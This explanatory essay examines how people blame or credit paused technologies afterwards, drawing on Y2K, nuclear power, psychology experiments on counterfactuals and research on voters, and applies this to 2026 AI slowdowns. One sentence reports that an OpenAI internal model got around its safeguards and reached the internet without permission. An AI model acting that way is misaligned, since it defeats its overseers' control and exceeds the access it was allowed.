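# How technology pauses are blamed or credited afterwards, and what this means for an AI pause

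## What is a counterfactual blame narrative, and why can the facts rarely settle it?

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if people had acted differently. A counterfactual blame narrative is a shared story in which people use such a claim to blame someone for a harm. People tell these stories about technologies that a government, a profession or a company has stopped or slowed. They have told them for decades about nuclear power in the United States and Germany, the insecticide DDT, genetically modified crops in Europe and research that biologists themselves halted, and have now begun to do so about artificial intelligence.

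One counterfactual blame narrative concerns nuclear power. American power companies burned coal for decades, and the smoke killed people. According to this narrative, if the companies had built more reactors, they would have burned less coal and fewer people would have died, so whoever held up the reactors shares the blame for the deaths. The coal and the smoke are matters of record, but how much coal the unbuilt reactors would have replaced, and how safely they would have run, are inferences. The narrative may still be true. The evidence for counterfactuals ranges from good to almost none, so each one has to be judged on its own evidence.

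### Stopping, slowing and repairing

In everyday speech "pause" covers several different acts, and what people can fairly blame on a halt depends on which of them took place.

- A pause is a deliberate, supposedly temporary stop to developing or using a technology. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is a small pause by a single firm.
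- A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of development without a full stop. Some AI companies call it pacing. Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors.
- A moratorium is a pause that a government, an international body or a profession adopts formally. In 1974 a committee of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms.
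- A de facto freeze is a halt that no one enacted as such, the product of costs, delays or withheld approvals. For about three decades after 1978 American utilities began no new reactors, though no national law forbade it.
- A phase-out is a legislated, permanent end to a technology already in use. Germany shut its last nuclear power stations in 2023 under such a law.
- Remediation is the repair of a hazard before it does harm, without a halt to the technology. In the late 1990s programmers corrected software that stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900, the fault known as Y2K.

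The Y2K effort fixed computer systems without pausing computing, but it belongs with the other cases because it is the clearest example of a feared disaster that did not happen.

Of the six, moratoria have been studied most closely. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve, from whaling to virus research. They trace the word to Roman law, where it meant a deferment of payment granted by the emperor, and define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. It is an intermediate option between consent and a ban, and it can end in a ban, in resumption, or in resumption under controls. Anyone who sets one up has to specify its scope, who adopts it, whom it binds, and the conditions on which it ends, which may be a date, an outside event, or a vote. A stated test that someone must meet before the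 pause ends is called an exit condition.

If nobody says beforehand what a moratorium is for, critics and defenders can each choose their own standard for judging it afterwards, which feeds disputes. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate modification of the global climate, and most did not explain what benefit the moratorium would bring or how. Some moratoria give people time to assess a risk, some state a position in a conflict of principle, and others help in negotiations. A moratorium used in negotiations can succeed by producing an agreement even if the danger that prompted it turns out to be slight.

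People disagree about what separates an AI pause from a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants development to slow but calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean control over when developers in a given jurisdiction build systems above a specified level of capability. The policy writer Anton Leicht sees a pause as a halt followed by a restart, perhaps from a worse position, and pacing as a choice of speed. He adds in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters promise benefits that would not arrive. If development slows but never stops, critics may still later blame some loss on "the AI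 pause".

### Five stories about the same kind of event

Five stories recur when people look back on a technology that someone halted, slowed or repaired.

In the overreaction story, the danger was never serious, and without the precaution life would have gone on much as it did, minus the expense. People who tell this story blame those who raised the alarm and often suspect them of profiting from it. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* recounts how, after January 2000 passed with only minor faults, the view spread that the Y2K alarm had been exaggerated, perhaps to make programmers a lot of money.

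In the prevention-success story, the disaster also never came, but it would have come without the pause or the repair. The people who gave the warning get credit, along with those who did the work. The two stories contradict each other about the danger, but no one can refute either by pointing out that nothing happened, since that is true in both.

Other critics tell the lost-benefits story, in which the technology would have saved lives or produced wealth or knowledge if it had not been paused. They blame the campaigners who demanded the pause and the officials who agreed to it. Critics of the restrictions on DDT, for example, count the malaria deaths that more spraying might have prevented. People who tell this story can accept that the technology had real dangers, as long as they think the pause did more harm than good.

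In the rivals-gained story, a country or firm paused alone, and rivals carried on and took the lead. Those who tell it blame the one that stopped, which they believe would have kept its place had it continued. They usually add that the pause did little for safety, because others advanced the technology anyway.

The last type is the lifted-too-soon story, which starts from a harm that did occur. People who tell it say that a longer pause, or one that covered more activities or countries, would have prevented the harm. They blame the people who ended the pause and those who won exemptions from it, rather than the pause itself.

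People can easily combine these stories and tell them in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for a slowdown, but he also warned in a single sentence that a failure to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He was forecasting both the lost-benefits story and the rivals-gained story.

### The preparedness paradox

Successful prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Davison, whom Slate interviewed about Y2K, described this as a political problem for anyone who acts early, because people who avoid a disaster then lack evidence that they succeeded. He thought the success of the Y2K repair might even hamper efforts against global warming, since the public had seen little go wrong and concluded that Y2K was a ruse.

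Public health workers face the same difficulty with vaccines. *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of a 2013 polio vaccination campaign in Israel, describes a "paradox of success" in which, once a campaign has made a disease rare, people fear it less and the campaign seems less necessary. Persuading people is very hard when health workers catch a threat before anyone falls ill. A public health physician told the researchers that a single case of polio would have made it much easier to vaccinate afterwards.

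The preparedness paradox is a reason not to treat the absence of a disaster as proof of a false alarm. But no disaster occurs when the danger was imaginary and the precaution useless, either, so anyone who cites the paradox to defend a past pause still has to show that the danger existed.

### How little a quiet outcome tells

Invented numbers can illustrate the difficulty precisely. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real and people address it, by a pause or a repair, there is a 95% chance that nothing resembling the feared disaster happens. If it is real and they don't address it, that chance is only 20%. If the danger isn't real, the chance is 98% whatever people do, because unrelated accidents that look like the feared disaster happen the other 2% of the time.

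Suppose people act on 1,000 such alarms, 500 about real dangers and 500 about unreal ones. No disaster follows in 475 of the real cases and 490 of the unreal ones. The danger was real in 475 of these 965 cases, so an observer who sees no disaster should lower their estimate that the danger was real only from 50% to 49%. Even though acting on the alarm cuts the disaster rate for a real danger from 80% to 5%, the observer learns almost nothing about whether the danger was real, because a danger that people have dealt with looks nearly the same from outside as one that never existed.

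A quiet outcome is far more informative when nobody treated the danger. Without treatment, only 100 of the 500 real dangers would have stayed quiet, along with the same 490 unreal ones, so 17% of those 590 quiet cases would be real dangers.

Both results come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(real | quiet) = P(real) × P(quiet | real) ÷ [P(real) × P(quiet | real) + P(unreal) × P(quiet | unreal)]

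P(real | quiet) is the probability that the danger was real, given a quiet outcome. The formula also works for people whose initial probability that the danger was real is not 50%.

| Starting belief that the danger is real | After a quiet outcome with treatment | After a quiet outcome in an untreated comparison case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 49% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 65% |

Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of a real danger at 10% and a believer puts it at 90%. If both watch a treated case pass quietly, they end up as far apart as they began, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. This partly explains why these arguments last for decades. Even a quiet untreated case would leave the believer at 65%, though a second, independent one would lower that to 27%. Trouble in an untreated case would instead raise the probability of a real danger to 98% for the observer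 who began at 50%.

### Comparison cases, and what they assume

Arguments about past pauses therefore depend on comparison cases, which are countries, firms or periods without the pause that people use to infer what the pause changed. Someone telling the overreaction story looks for a place that took no precautions and came to no harm, while the most useful case for the prevention-success story is a place that took none and suffered.

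The fall to 17% assumes that the comparison case faced the same danger and had no help. People who thought Y2K overblown pointed to South Korea and Russia, which had done little to prepare and came through safely. The reply in The Conversation is that software patches went out worldwide, so those who prepared protected those who did not. In the invented example, if other people's repairs protected the comparison case as well as its own would have, a real danger would cause no trouble there 95% of the time too, and belief would go back up to 49%. If there was an even chance that such protection reached it, belief would be 37%. The assumption of equal danger fails if the comparison case had less at stake to begin with, which may be why it took no precautions.

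Stories about losses need a similar check. If a country carried on with a technology and prospered, some of its gains may have come from customers or researchers who left the country that stopped. Comparing the two countries would then overstate what the second one lost by stopping. If a pause binds every country, none is left for comparison, and the pause can only be compared with the period before it.

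The facts can sometimes settle the matter, however, because people can also gather evidence by testing for a danger before they fix it. The Conversation cites code reviews and preparedness exercises as evidence that the Y2K bug would have done much more damage if programmers had left it alone. Testing a system before it is repaired in effect shows what would happen without the repair, with the advantage that the comparison is between two states of the same system.

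In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI development needs to slow down, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). People immediately began to dispute their motives. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who saw Amodei's plan as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since delayed training. OpenAI did so after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), while Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the US Congress that would go further and let the government block dangerous models.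 If nothing terrible follows, people could say with equal justification that these measures were an overreaction or that they prevented a disaster. Better evidence may come from inside the companies. Amodei says that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, The Straits Times reported, but we would need to know how many of them Anthropic would have fixed anyway before crediting the delay.

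## How do people judge what would have happened without the pause?

People can form an opinion about a past pause even when they have no comparison case, by imagining how things would have gone without it. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have run experiments on how people imagine such alternatives and what they conclude from them. The experiments cover topics such as car accidents, presidents and epidemics. None tested a pause on a technology, so everything below about pauses is inferred from how people behaved in other settings.

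### Why a pause is easy to imagine away

In 1986 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed norm theory to explain why some events seem abnormal. When something happens, people use memories and general beliefs to work out, on the spot, what would normally have happened instead. The more easily they can imagine that alternative, the more abnormal the real outcome seems. Kahneman and Miller used the term mutability for how easily people can imagine a feature of a situation being different. Effort and actions are easy to imagine differently, while height and gravity are hard, as Markman and Dyczewski explain in *Mental Simulation*.

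In a classic experiment, people read about a man who had a car accident on his way home. In one version he left the office at an unusual time and took his usual route, and in the other he left at the usual time and took an unusual route. When participants imagined how he could have avoided the accident, they tended to change whichever detail was unusual, according to *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality*. People can imagine changing a detail without believing that it caused the accident. In a similar story, a drunk driver swerves into a man taking an unusual route home. People say the drunk driver caused the crash, but their "if only" thoughts are about the route, according to Byrne's review *Counterfactual Thought* (2016).

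When people imagine how events could have gone differently, they also tend to change a deliberate action rather than the reason for it. Byrne gives the example of Paul, who goes to a party because he wants to meet old friends. Readers think "if only Paul had not gone to the party", and do not imagine that he had no wish to see his friends.

Technologies ordinarily keep developing, so a pause is unusual. It is also deliberate, and usually a response to a danger. If things go badly afterwards, norm theory suggests that people will think "if only they had not paused" more readily than "if only the technology had been safer", even though the danger was the reason for the pause. For example, someone who knows that coal smoke killed people may still think first of the nuclear reactors that nobody built.

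People should be less inclined to imagine a world without the pause when nothing remarkable follows it. In a study of stories about an exam, participants dwelt on exceptional events, such as a mother's sudden illness, only when the result was also exceptional, as when an outstanding student failed. By analogy, a pause followed by ordinary years may attract little attention until a crisis comes. Byrne adds that people imagine alternatives more often after bad events than after good ones, and that they mostly imagine better outcomes (upward counterfactuals) rather than worse ones (downward counterfactuals). After a crisis, then, people are likely to imagine that things would have gone better without the pause before they imagine that things would have gone worse.

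A pause that lasts long enough may come to seem normal. After thirty years without new reactors, building one is the exceptional decision, and if the new reactor failed, people would probably imagine that it had never been built and say the pause was lifted too soon. A de facto freeze has no single decision behind it, so critics who want to imagine events without it first have to pick a decision that could have gone differently.

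Blame also depends on what people think would have happened under the rejected alternative. Markman and Dyczewski describe an experiment in which participants were told about a woman who died of an allergic reaction to a meal her boss had ordered for her. They gave the boss a larger causal role if the other dish he had considered was free of the allergen than if both dishes contained it. The participants knew what was in the other dish, but nobody can check what would have happened without a technology pause, so people with different sympathies can assume different outcomes.

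### Three choices between imagination and blame

Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024), in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, argue that people imagine what would have happened in whichever way supports the moral judgment they already want to make. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People do it with facts too, but imagined alternatives suit the purpose better because they take less work to produce and no one can rerun history to refute them. Effron and colleagues identify three choices people make, usually without noticing, as they move from imagining an alternative to making a judgment.

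People first choose which alternative to imagine, especially whether it is better or worse than reality. Researchers asked Americans what the COVID-19 situation would be like if Donald Trump had beaten Joe Biden in 2020. Republicans tended to agree that it would be much better, while Democrats tended to agree that it would be much worse.

The second choice is whether to stress how the alternative differs from reality or how it resembles it. McMullen and Markman (2002) say that every counterfactual has a double meaning, because the event could have happened but did not. Suppose a driver pulls out without checking the mirrors and brakes just as a truck rushes past. He may feel relieved that the truck missed him, or frightened or ashamed that it nearly hit him. Psychologists call the first response contrast, because he compares reality with the alternative, and the second assimilation, because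 he treats the alternative almost as though it had happened.

Effron and colleagues set out the four combinations of these two choices in a two-by-two table. The version here adds invented remarks about a pause.

| What people imagine | Stressing the difference (contrast) | Stressing the likeness (assimilation) |
|---|---|---|
| Something better (upward) | Condemn: "Without the pause we would have had cheap, clean power, and we have neither." | Condone: "The pause very nearly won us a treaty." |
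| Something worse (downward) | Condone: "Without the pause there would have been an accident, and there was none." | Condemn: "The pause very nearly caused blackouts." |

People can judge a pause by contrast, comparing it with a world that had no pause. In assimilation, they imagine the same pause turning out better or worse than it did, and judge it partly by that imagined result.

Researchers have found all four patterns, though in other settings. In a contrast with a worse alternative, Americans felt less outrage about their soldiers' abuse of Iraqi prisoners after being prompted to imagine whether Saddam Hussein would have done worse. In a contrast with a better one, people judge someone more harshly for negligence when they think of how that person could have taken more care. People judge a lie less harshly after imagining how it could have been true, especially if it suits their politics,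 because they treat the better alternative as half real. The fourth pattern appeared in an experiment about a student who tried to burn a classmate and failed. Participants blamed her more if they imagined her succeeding, but only when she had no good reason to want to hurt the classmate.

Finally, people choose how much weight to give to what they have imagined. Two people can agree that a disaster nearly happened, but one may see grounds for blame while the other dismisses it because no harm resulted. In a study by Effron and colleagues, among people who agreed that a catastrophic cyberattack had nearly occurred under Biden, Trump supporters blamed him more than Biden supporters did.

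Four of the five stories about pauses belong in the contrast column. The lost-benefits and rivals-gained stories compare reality with a better alternative, and the prevention-success story compares it with a worse one. The lifted-too-soon story also uses a better alternative, but the blame falls on whoever ended the pause. The overreaction story fits the table less neatly because its main claim is that there would have been no disaster even without the precaution. Psychologists call this kind of belief a semifactual. Effron and colleagues leave open how motives affect semifactuals, so their framework explains least about the story people most often tell about Y2K.

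They end by suggesting that imagination may be the only limit on whom people can blame or excuse. This goes further than their own evidence. They accept that people mostly imagine alternatives that obey the laws of nature and change something recent, so a voter who wants to blame the other party for a bad economy will probably pick its recent leaders rather than long-dead ones. Much of the evidence that motives matter also comes from experiments the three ran themselves, mostly on American party politics.

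### Blame for disasters that never happened

Epstude, Effron and Roese (2022), in *Polarized imagination*, ran four of these experiments, with 1,186 Democrats and Republicans in all. In the first three, partisans were more likely to produce and accept counterfactuals that suited their political views, whether these were better or worse than what had happened. This overrode the general preference for imagining something better. *Thinking about possibilities*, the introduction to the same journal issue, describes an example in which researchers asked people to imagine that Trump or Biden had never passed a disputed set of tax cuts. Strong partisans were more likely than other people to find an imagined outcome plausible if it favoured their side.

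The fourth experiment concerned near misses, one of which was a possible war between the United States and North Korea during Trump's presidency. Earlier research had found that people blame someone more the closer that person comes to causing harm. Epstude and colleagues found that this effect was stronger among people who opposed the leader involved.

*When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?* (Roese, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale by changing how close the disaster seemed, in two preregistered experiments with 1,927 Americans in total. According to Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* (2026), roughly equal numbers of Trump and Biden supporters read about six catastrophes that had not occurred, including a North Korean nuclear attack and a pandemic that killed a third of Americans. Some participants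 read that each catastrophe had almost happened and wrote down why it came so close. The others read that it had been a distant prospect and wrote down why it did not happen. Everyone then rated how much blame each president deserved.

Participants blamed presidents more for catastrophes that the researchers had described as close to happening, especially when judging the president they opposed. They also thought that the same catastrophe had come closer to happening under that president. The wording may have raised the general level of blame, since the researchers asked in one question how much blame a president deserved "for nearly allowing" a nuclear strike, which presupposes that he nearly did. The wording cannot easily explain why closeness affected opponents' blame more than supporters', because both groups answered the same question.

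The researchers also asked about praise, for example for a cyberattack that did not happen while a president was in office. Participants did not praise the president they supported any more than the one they opposed. If the same held for pauses, a government's opponents would be quick to blame it for a shortage that its pause almost caused, but its supporters would be no quicker than its opponents to credit it with an accident that the pause averted. This is consistent with election research on disaster spending, which suggests that voters reward relief more than preparation. However, the researchers found only that party loyalty did not increase praise, and people may still give credit for prevention for other reasons.

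In *Understanding “almost”*, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum found that participants said something almost happened when a small change to the event that mattered would have been enough to bring it about. A single stuck valve, or a vote that one member could have reversed by changing sides, therefore makes a better near-disaster story than a risk that built up over years. Critics of a pause can tell such a story about a winter when the power almost failed, and its defenders can tell one about a test in which the technology almost got out of control.

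### Choosing the comparison

In the partisan experiments, people mostly came up with the alternative themselves. In real disputes, someone else often suggests one, and that suggestion can change people's judgment. Byrne describes a study in which people heard a lawyer discuss an attack. If the lawyer suggested that the victim could have changed the outcome by behaving differently, listeners blamed the victim more and the attacker less. If the lawyer suggested that different behaviour would have changed nothing, they blamed the victim less and the attacker more.

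*Calculated Comparisons* (Amemiya, Heyman and Walker, 2024) examined what happens when the suggestion takes the form of a comparison case. Its two studies each included 120 American college students and 120 adults recruited online. Everyone read about a new virus in five places. Hawaii adopted a measure called Policy A on the fifth day, and its cases immediately began to fall. Oregon, California, the Japanese island of Hokkaido and Te Waipounamu, New Zealand's South Island, did nothing. In one version of the graph, cases kept rising in the two American states and fell by themselves on the two islands. In another version, cases kept rising on the islands and fell by themselves in the states.

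Participants all saw the same five curves but read different paragraphs about what scientists believed. Some read that the virus would follow similar paths in all island regions, and others that it would follow similar paths throughout the United States. Participants could thus infer which places to compare Hawaii with. Depending on the version they read, the curves for those places implied either that cases would have kept rising without the policy or that they would have fallen anyway.

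Participants then rated how likely it was that Policy A had caused the fall, from 0 to 100.

| Participants | Average rating when the matching places kept rising | Average rating when the matching places fell anyway | Standardised effect (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 75 | 52 | 0.37 |
| Online adults | 75 | 40 | 0.48 |

Changing the comparison moved the online adults from thinking that the policy probably worked to thinking that it probably did not, even though the facts about Hawaii were the same. Their ratings very closely followed what they thought would have happened without the policy. Those who thought Hawaii would have done worse rated the policy's influence at 79 on average, while those who thought cases would have fallen anyway rated it at 24. When participants explained their ratings, about half mentioned the comparison places that the researchers had emphasised, and fewer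 than a fifth looked only at Hawaii.

None of these people reasoned badly. The scientists in the story had told them which places resembled Hawaii, and they used that information. In a smaller study, 43 students read about an insect infestation in a Pennsylvania town whose inhabitants had left, and saw figures for two other Pennsylvania towns and two in Southeast Asia. Nobody told them which towns to use, but their ratings were still 24 points higher when the figures for the Pennsylvania towns suggested that leaving had helped than when they suggested the opposite. People seem to prefer the better-matched case when they can tell which one it is, and that limits how much imagination alone can sway their judgment.

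In the second main study, Amemiya and colleagues asked a new group to imagine being politicians. Half were to imagine strongly believing that Policy A would work, and half that it would not. They could show one of four graphs on the evening news: Hawaii alone, Hawaii with the two places where cases rose, Hawaii with the two where cases fell, or all five places. Among the students, 91% chose a one-sided graph, with only one pair of comparison places, and 6% showed everything. Among the online adults, 61% chose a one-sided graph and 35% showed everything. One adult who showed everything said that leaving some places out would be "using partial data in order to lie".

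People who chose one pair overwhelmingly chose the pair that helped their side. Among online adults, the odds of showing the places where cases rose were about 90 times as high for those assigned to defend the policy as for those assigned to oppose it. Among students, they were about 173 times as high. Participants' own politics did not predict which graph they picked, so they were following their assigned role. Of those who showed one pair, 41% of students and 53% of online adults afterwards explained why their pair was more like Hawaii, although nobody in this study had told them that either pair was. Their reasons included the outlook Americans share, for the American states, and the geography islands share, for the islands.

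The researchers told these participants to persuade, so the study shows that ordinary people know how to choose a comparison for effect, but not how often they do so unprompted. But people who argue about pauses for a living also choose which comparison to make, as critics of the Y2K repair did when they pointed to Italy, and they have more time to prepare a justification.

### When a precaution works

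*If it works we didn't need it* (Kominsky, Reardon and Bonawitz, 2021) is closer to the subject of pauses because it examines how people judge costly precautions. In one of its stories, repairing a town's cracked dam forced half the inhabitants to move. In the other, a power company used rolling blackouts during the hottest weeks of the year to prevent wildfires. Participants rated each measure both before and after they learned the outcome, on a scale from 0 ("didn't do enough") through 50 ("appropriate response") to 100 ("complete overreaction").

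Even before they knew the outcome, participants leaned towards calling the measures overreactions. In the first experiment, with 320 people, overreaction ratings for the dam repair averaged 76 when the risk of failure was low and 56 when it was high. In the second, with 321 people, ratings given after participants learned the outcome averaged 57 if the disaster had not happened and 42 if it had. Kominsky and colleagues conclude that people tend to see a successful precaution as an overreaction. They relate this to a remark by Anthony Fauci, a leading American health official during the COVID-19 pandemic, that whoever seems to be overreacting is probably doing the right thing.

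The ratings in the second experiment support a milder reading. They averaged about 65 before people knew the outcome, fell towards "appropriate" after a success, and fell much further after a disaster. People had suspected from the start that the precaution was excessive, and its success removed only part of that suspicion rather than turning them against it. Their remaining suspicion is not obviously irrational, since a quiet outcome after treatment is very weak evidence about whether the danger was real.

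The third experiment, with 481 people, included statements about what would have happened without the measure. Participants who read that things would have gone well moved nearly 5 points towards "overreaction", while those who read that things would have gone badly moved about 3 points the other way. One statement claimed that the sea god Poseidon would have saved the dam, but how believable a statement was made no detectable difference.

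These results should be read with some caution because the rating scale was new and the stories did not affect the participants' own lives. The researchers also excluded many people for failing comprehension checks, including nearly half of all participants in the second experiment. Still, it is encouraging for anyone who defends a precaution that participants in the first experiment were less inclined to see an overreaction when the story spelled out how the measure was connected to the outcome.

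### Hindsight and omission

Hindsight bias also affects how people look back on a pause. It is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British won, some that the Gurkhas won, and some read no outcome. Markman and Dyczewski report that people who had read an outcome thought it had been more likely from the start than did people who had read none. After a pause, people can likewise come to believe that a danger was always slight if it never materialised, or that any competent official should have seen it coming if it did.

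Thinking about counterfactuals can reduce hindsight bias or make it worse. Fischhoff and a colleague reduced the bias by asking people to consider how events could have turned out differently. Other researchers found that counterfactuals can increase it when people use them to explain the outcome. For example, a sports fan who says that the team would have won but for an injury makes the defeat seem inevitable once the injury occurred. "We would have led the world if we had not paused" has the same form, and repeating it may make the loss of the lead seem like a certain result of the pause when it was only one of several possibilities.

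The other bias, omission bias, is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal or greater harm that follows from doing nothing. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill some unvaccinated children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself cause deaths. Many participants refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease. In 2003 Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb reported little sign of the bias in vaccination decisions when they asked the questions differently. Baron and Ritov replied a year later with new experiments that again showed the bias, though some participants preferred to act. They attributed most of the bias to a distinction between causing harm directly and causing it indirectly.

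Omission bias may protect people who pause a technology from blame. An official who permits an insecticide that poisons people has contributed to the harm fairly directly, whereas if the official forbids it and malaria spreads, mosquitoes cause the deaths. Norm theory implies the opposite, because the pause is the deliberate act, and so the event that people imagine not happening. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on what people regard as the normal course of events. Stopping a product that is already in use looks like an action, while withholding approval from a new one looks more like inaction. A publicly announced moratorium may therefore attract more blame than a de facto freeze that does just as much harm, but no one has tested this.

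### How much carries over to a real pause

In the main experiments on partisanship, comparisons and precautions, Americans gave verdicts within minutes, mostly on simplified or invented cases. But disputes about a pause last for decades and involve organisations with money at stake and experts who can produce new evidence. The results on partisanship are likely to apply best where one party imposed the pause and another opposed it. Where support for a pause cuts across parties, loyalty to a company or an environmental movement may or may not have a similar effect.

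The comparison-region result is a safer guide because real disputes about a pause have the same structure. People agree on what happened in the place that paused, but several other places did not pause, and it is uncertain which of them resembles the one that did. Someone who hears only one comparison should ask what the others would have suggested and why the speaker left them out. The speaker's motive doesn't show whether the claim is true, though. The participants who played politicians chose their graphs to win an argument, but one of the two sides may still have been right about Policy A.

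Effron and colleagues suggest that people deliberately imagine both better and worse alternatives, consider how each differs from reality and how it resembles it, and try giving the result more and less weight. For a pause, a critic who counts the lives lost to the delay would be asked to describe the accident it might have prevented, and a defender to describe the benefits it might have delayed. The defender may also need to explain how the pause would have stopped the harm, because in the dam and wildfire experiments the absence of harm did little by itself to persuade people that a precaution had been necessary.

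## Who has a reason to praise or blame a pause afterwards?

The participants in those experiments had little stake in what they decided. In a real dispute, the politicians who imposed a pause may face re-election, companies may have lost sales because of it, and campaign groups may need to show their donors a victory. These interests help explain which claims the public hears most often.

### Do voters reward prevention?

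A government that pauses a dangerous technology asks voters to give something up now to avoid a harm that may never come. Governments ask the same when they spend money preparing for floods and hurricanes, and political scientists have studied how voters respond.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county-level data on American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending and estimates of disaster damage. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. They then compared each county's results across elections, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better when it had recently spent more there.

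Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county is estimated to have gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, at a cost of about $27,000 in relief for each extra vote nationally. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. In line with these incentives, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

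Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. A 1% increase over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage in the following cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the fall was worth about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Because flood defences outlast a presidential term, Healy and Malhotra then added savings from later years, assuming that defences lose 6% of their value annually and discounting future savings at 4% a year. This brought the total to about $15 for each dollar.

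That figure is imprecise, since the margin of error on the 0.105% alone implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project it funded would probably save less. But even the bottom of the range suggests that preparedness paid for itself, though politicians gained nothing from it.

Healy and Malhotra then tested several explanations. Voters were as indifferent to projects that began and ended within one presidential term as to longer ones, where they might not know which president deserved the credit. They ignored large projects as well as small ones. But relief paid to individuals won votes, while relief for whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward it if they received it personally. Voters may therefore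 have ignored preparedness spending more because so little was paid to them personally than because they dislike prevention. Even so, a government that pauses a technology usually has no such payments to make.

### Why a sensible voter might withhold credit

Voters who do not reward prevention may be reasoning well. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention, re-elect them anyway, and would punish anyone who spent more. As Hartmann (2023) explains in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, these voters can see the spending but do not know how likely a disaster was or whether the politician is corrupt. In the model, corrupt politicians spend on prevention even when it is useless, because they can profit from it.

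In an invented example, 20 out of 100 politicians are corrupt and always spend on prevention. The other 80 spend only when the danger is serious, which is 30% of the time, so on average 24 of them spend. Of the 44 who spend, 20 are corrupt, so a voter who sees a politician spend on prevention should raise their estimate of the chance that the politician is corrupt from 20% to 45%. Honest politicians who foresee this suspicion have a reason not to spend even when the danger is serious. Voters may have a similar problem with a pause if they cannot tell whether an official has seen a real danger or is protecting a rival industry.

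Hartmann tested a related idea in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Participants chose between invented candidates for parliament after learning what each had done about floods and whether it had worked. They preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness, but they valued effective preparedness about as highly as relief. They were also more likely to reward preparedness after repeatedly seeing it succeed. Hartmann found no evidence that their pessimism about preparedness came from a fear of corruption, so the experiment is stronger evidence that voters doubt prevention works than for Gailmard and Patty's explanation of why voters are suspicious. Hartmann could simply tell participants that a policy had been effective, but a government that has paused a technology has to persuade voters that the pause worked.

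### What voters say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters care about prevention, not only relief. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. A second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about COVID-19, again found a strong preference for prevention. In one experiment, participants judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

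Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes, and found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures solely for disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of legislature-referred measures on all subjects. Eleven referendums are too few to show that prevention is more popular than other causes, but the results suggest that voters are not generally indifferent to it.

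The two sets of findings are compatible, because Healy and Malhotra measured how votes changed with spending, not what voters wanted. People cannot reward spending they have not heard about, and journalists are more likely to cover a rescue than a new flood wall. Participants in the survey experiment, by contrast, read exactly what each governor had done.

Telling people how much preparation can save makes them somewhat more willing to fund it. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Those who received no extra information gave preparedness about $44 million on average. Those who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more, a modest increase for such a large claimed saving. People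 who had been affected by disasters did not want noticeably more preparedness than other people.

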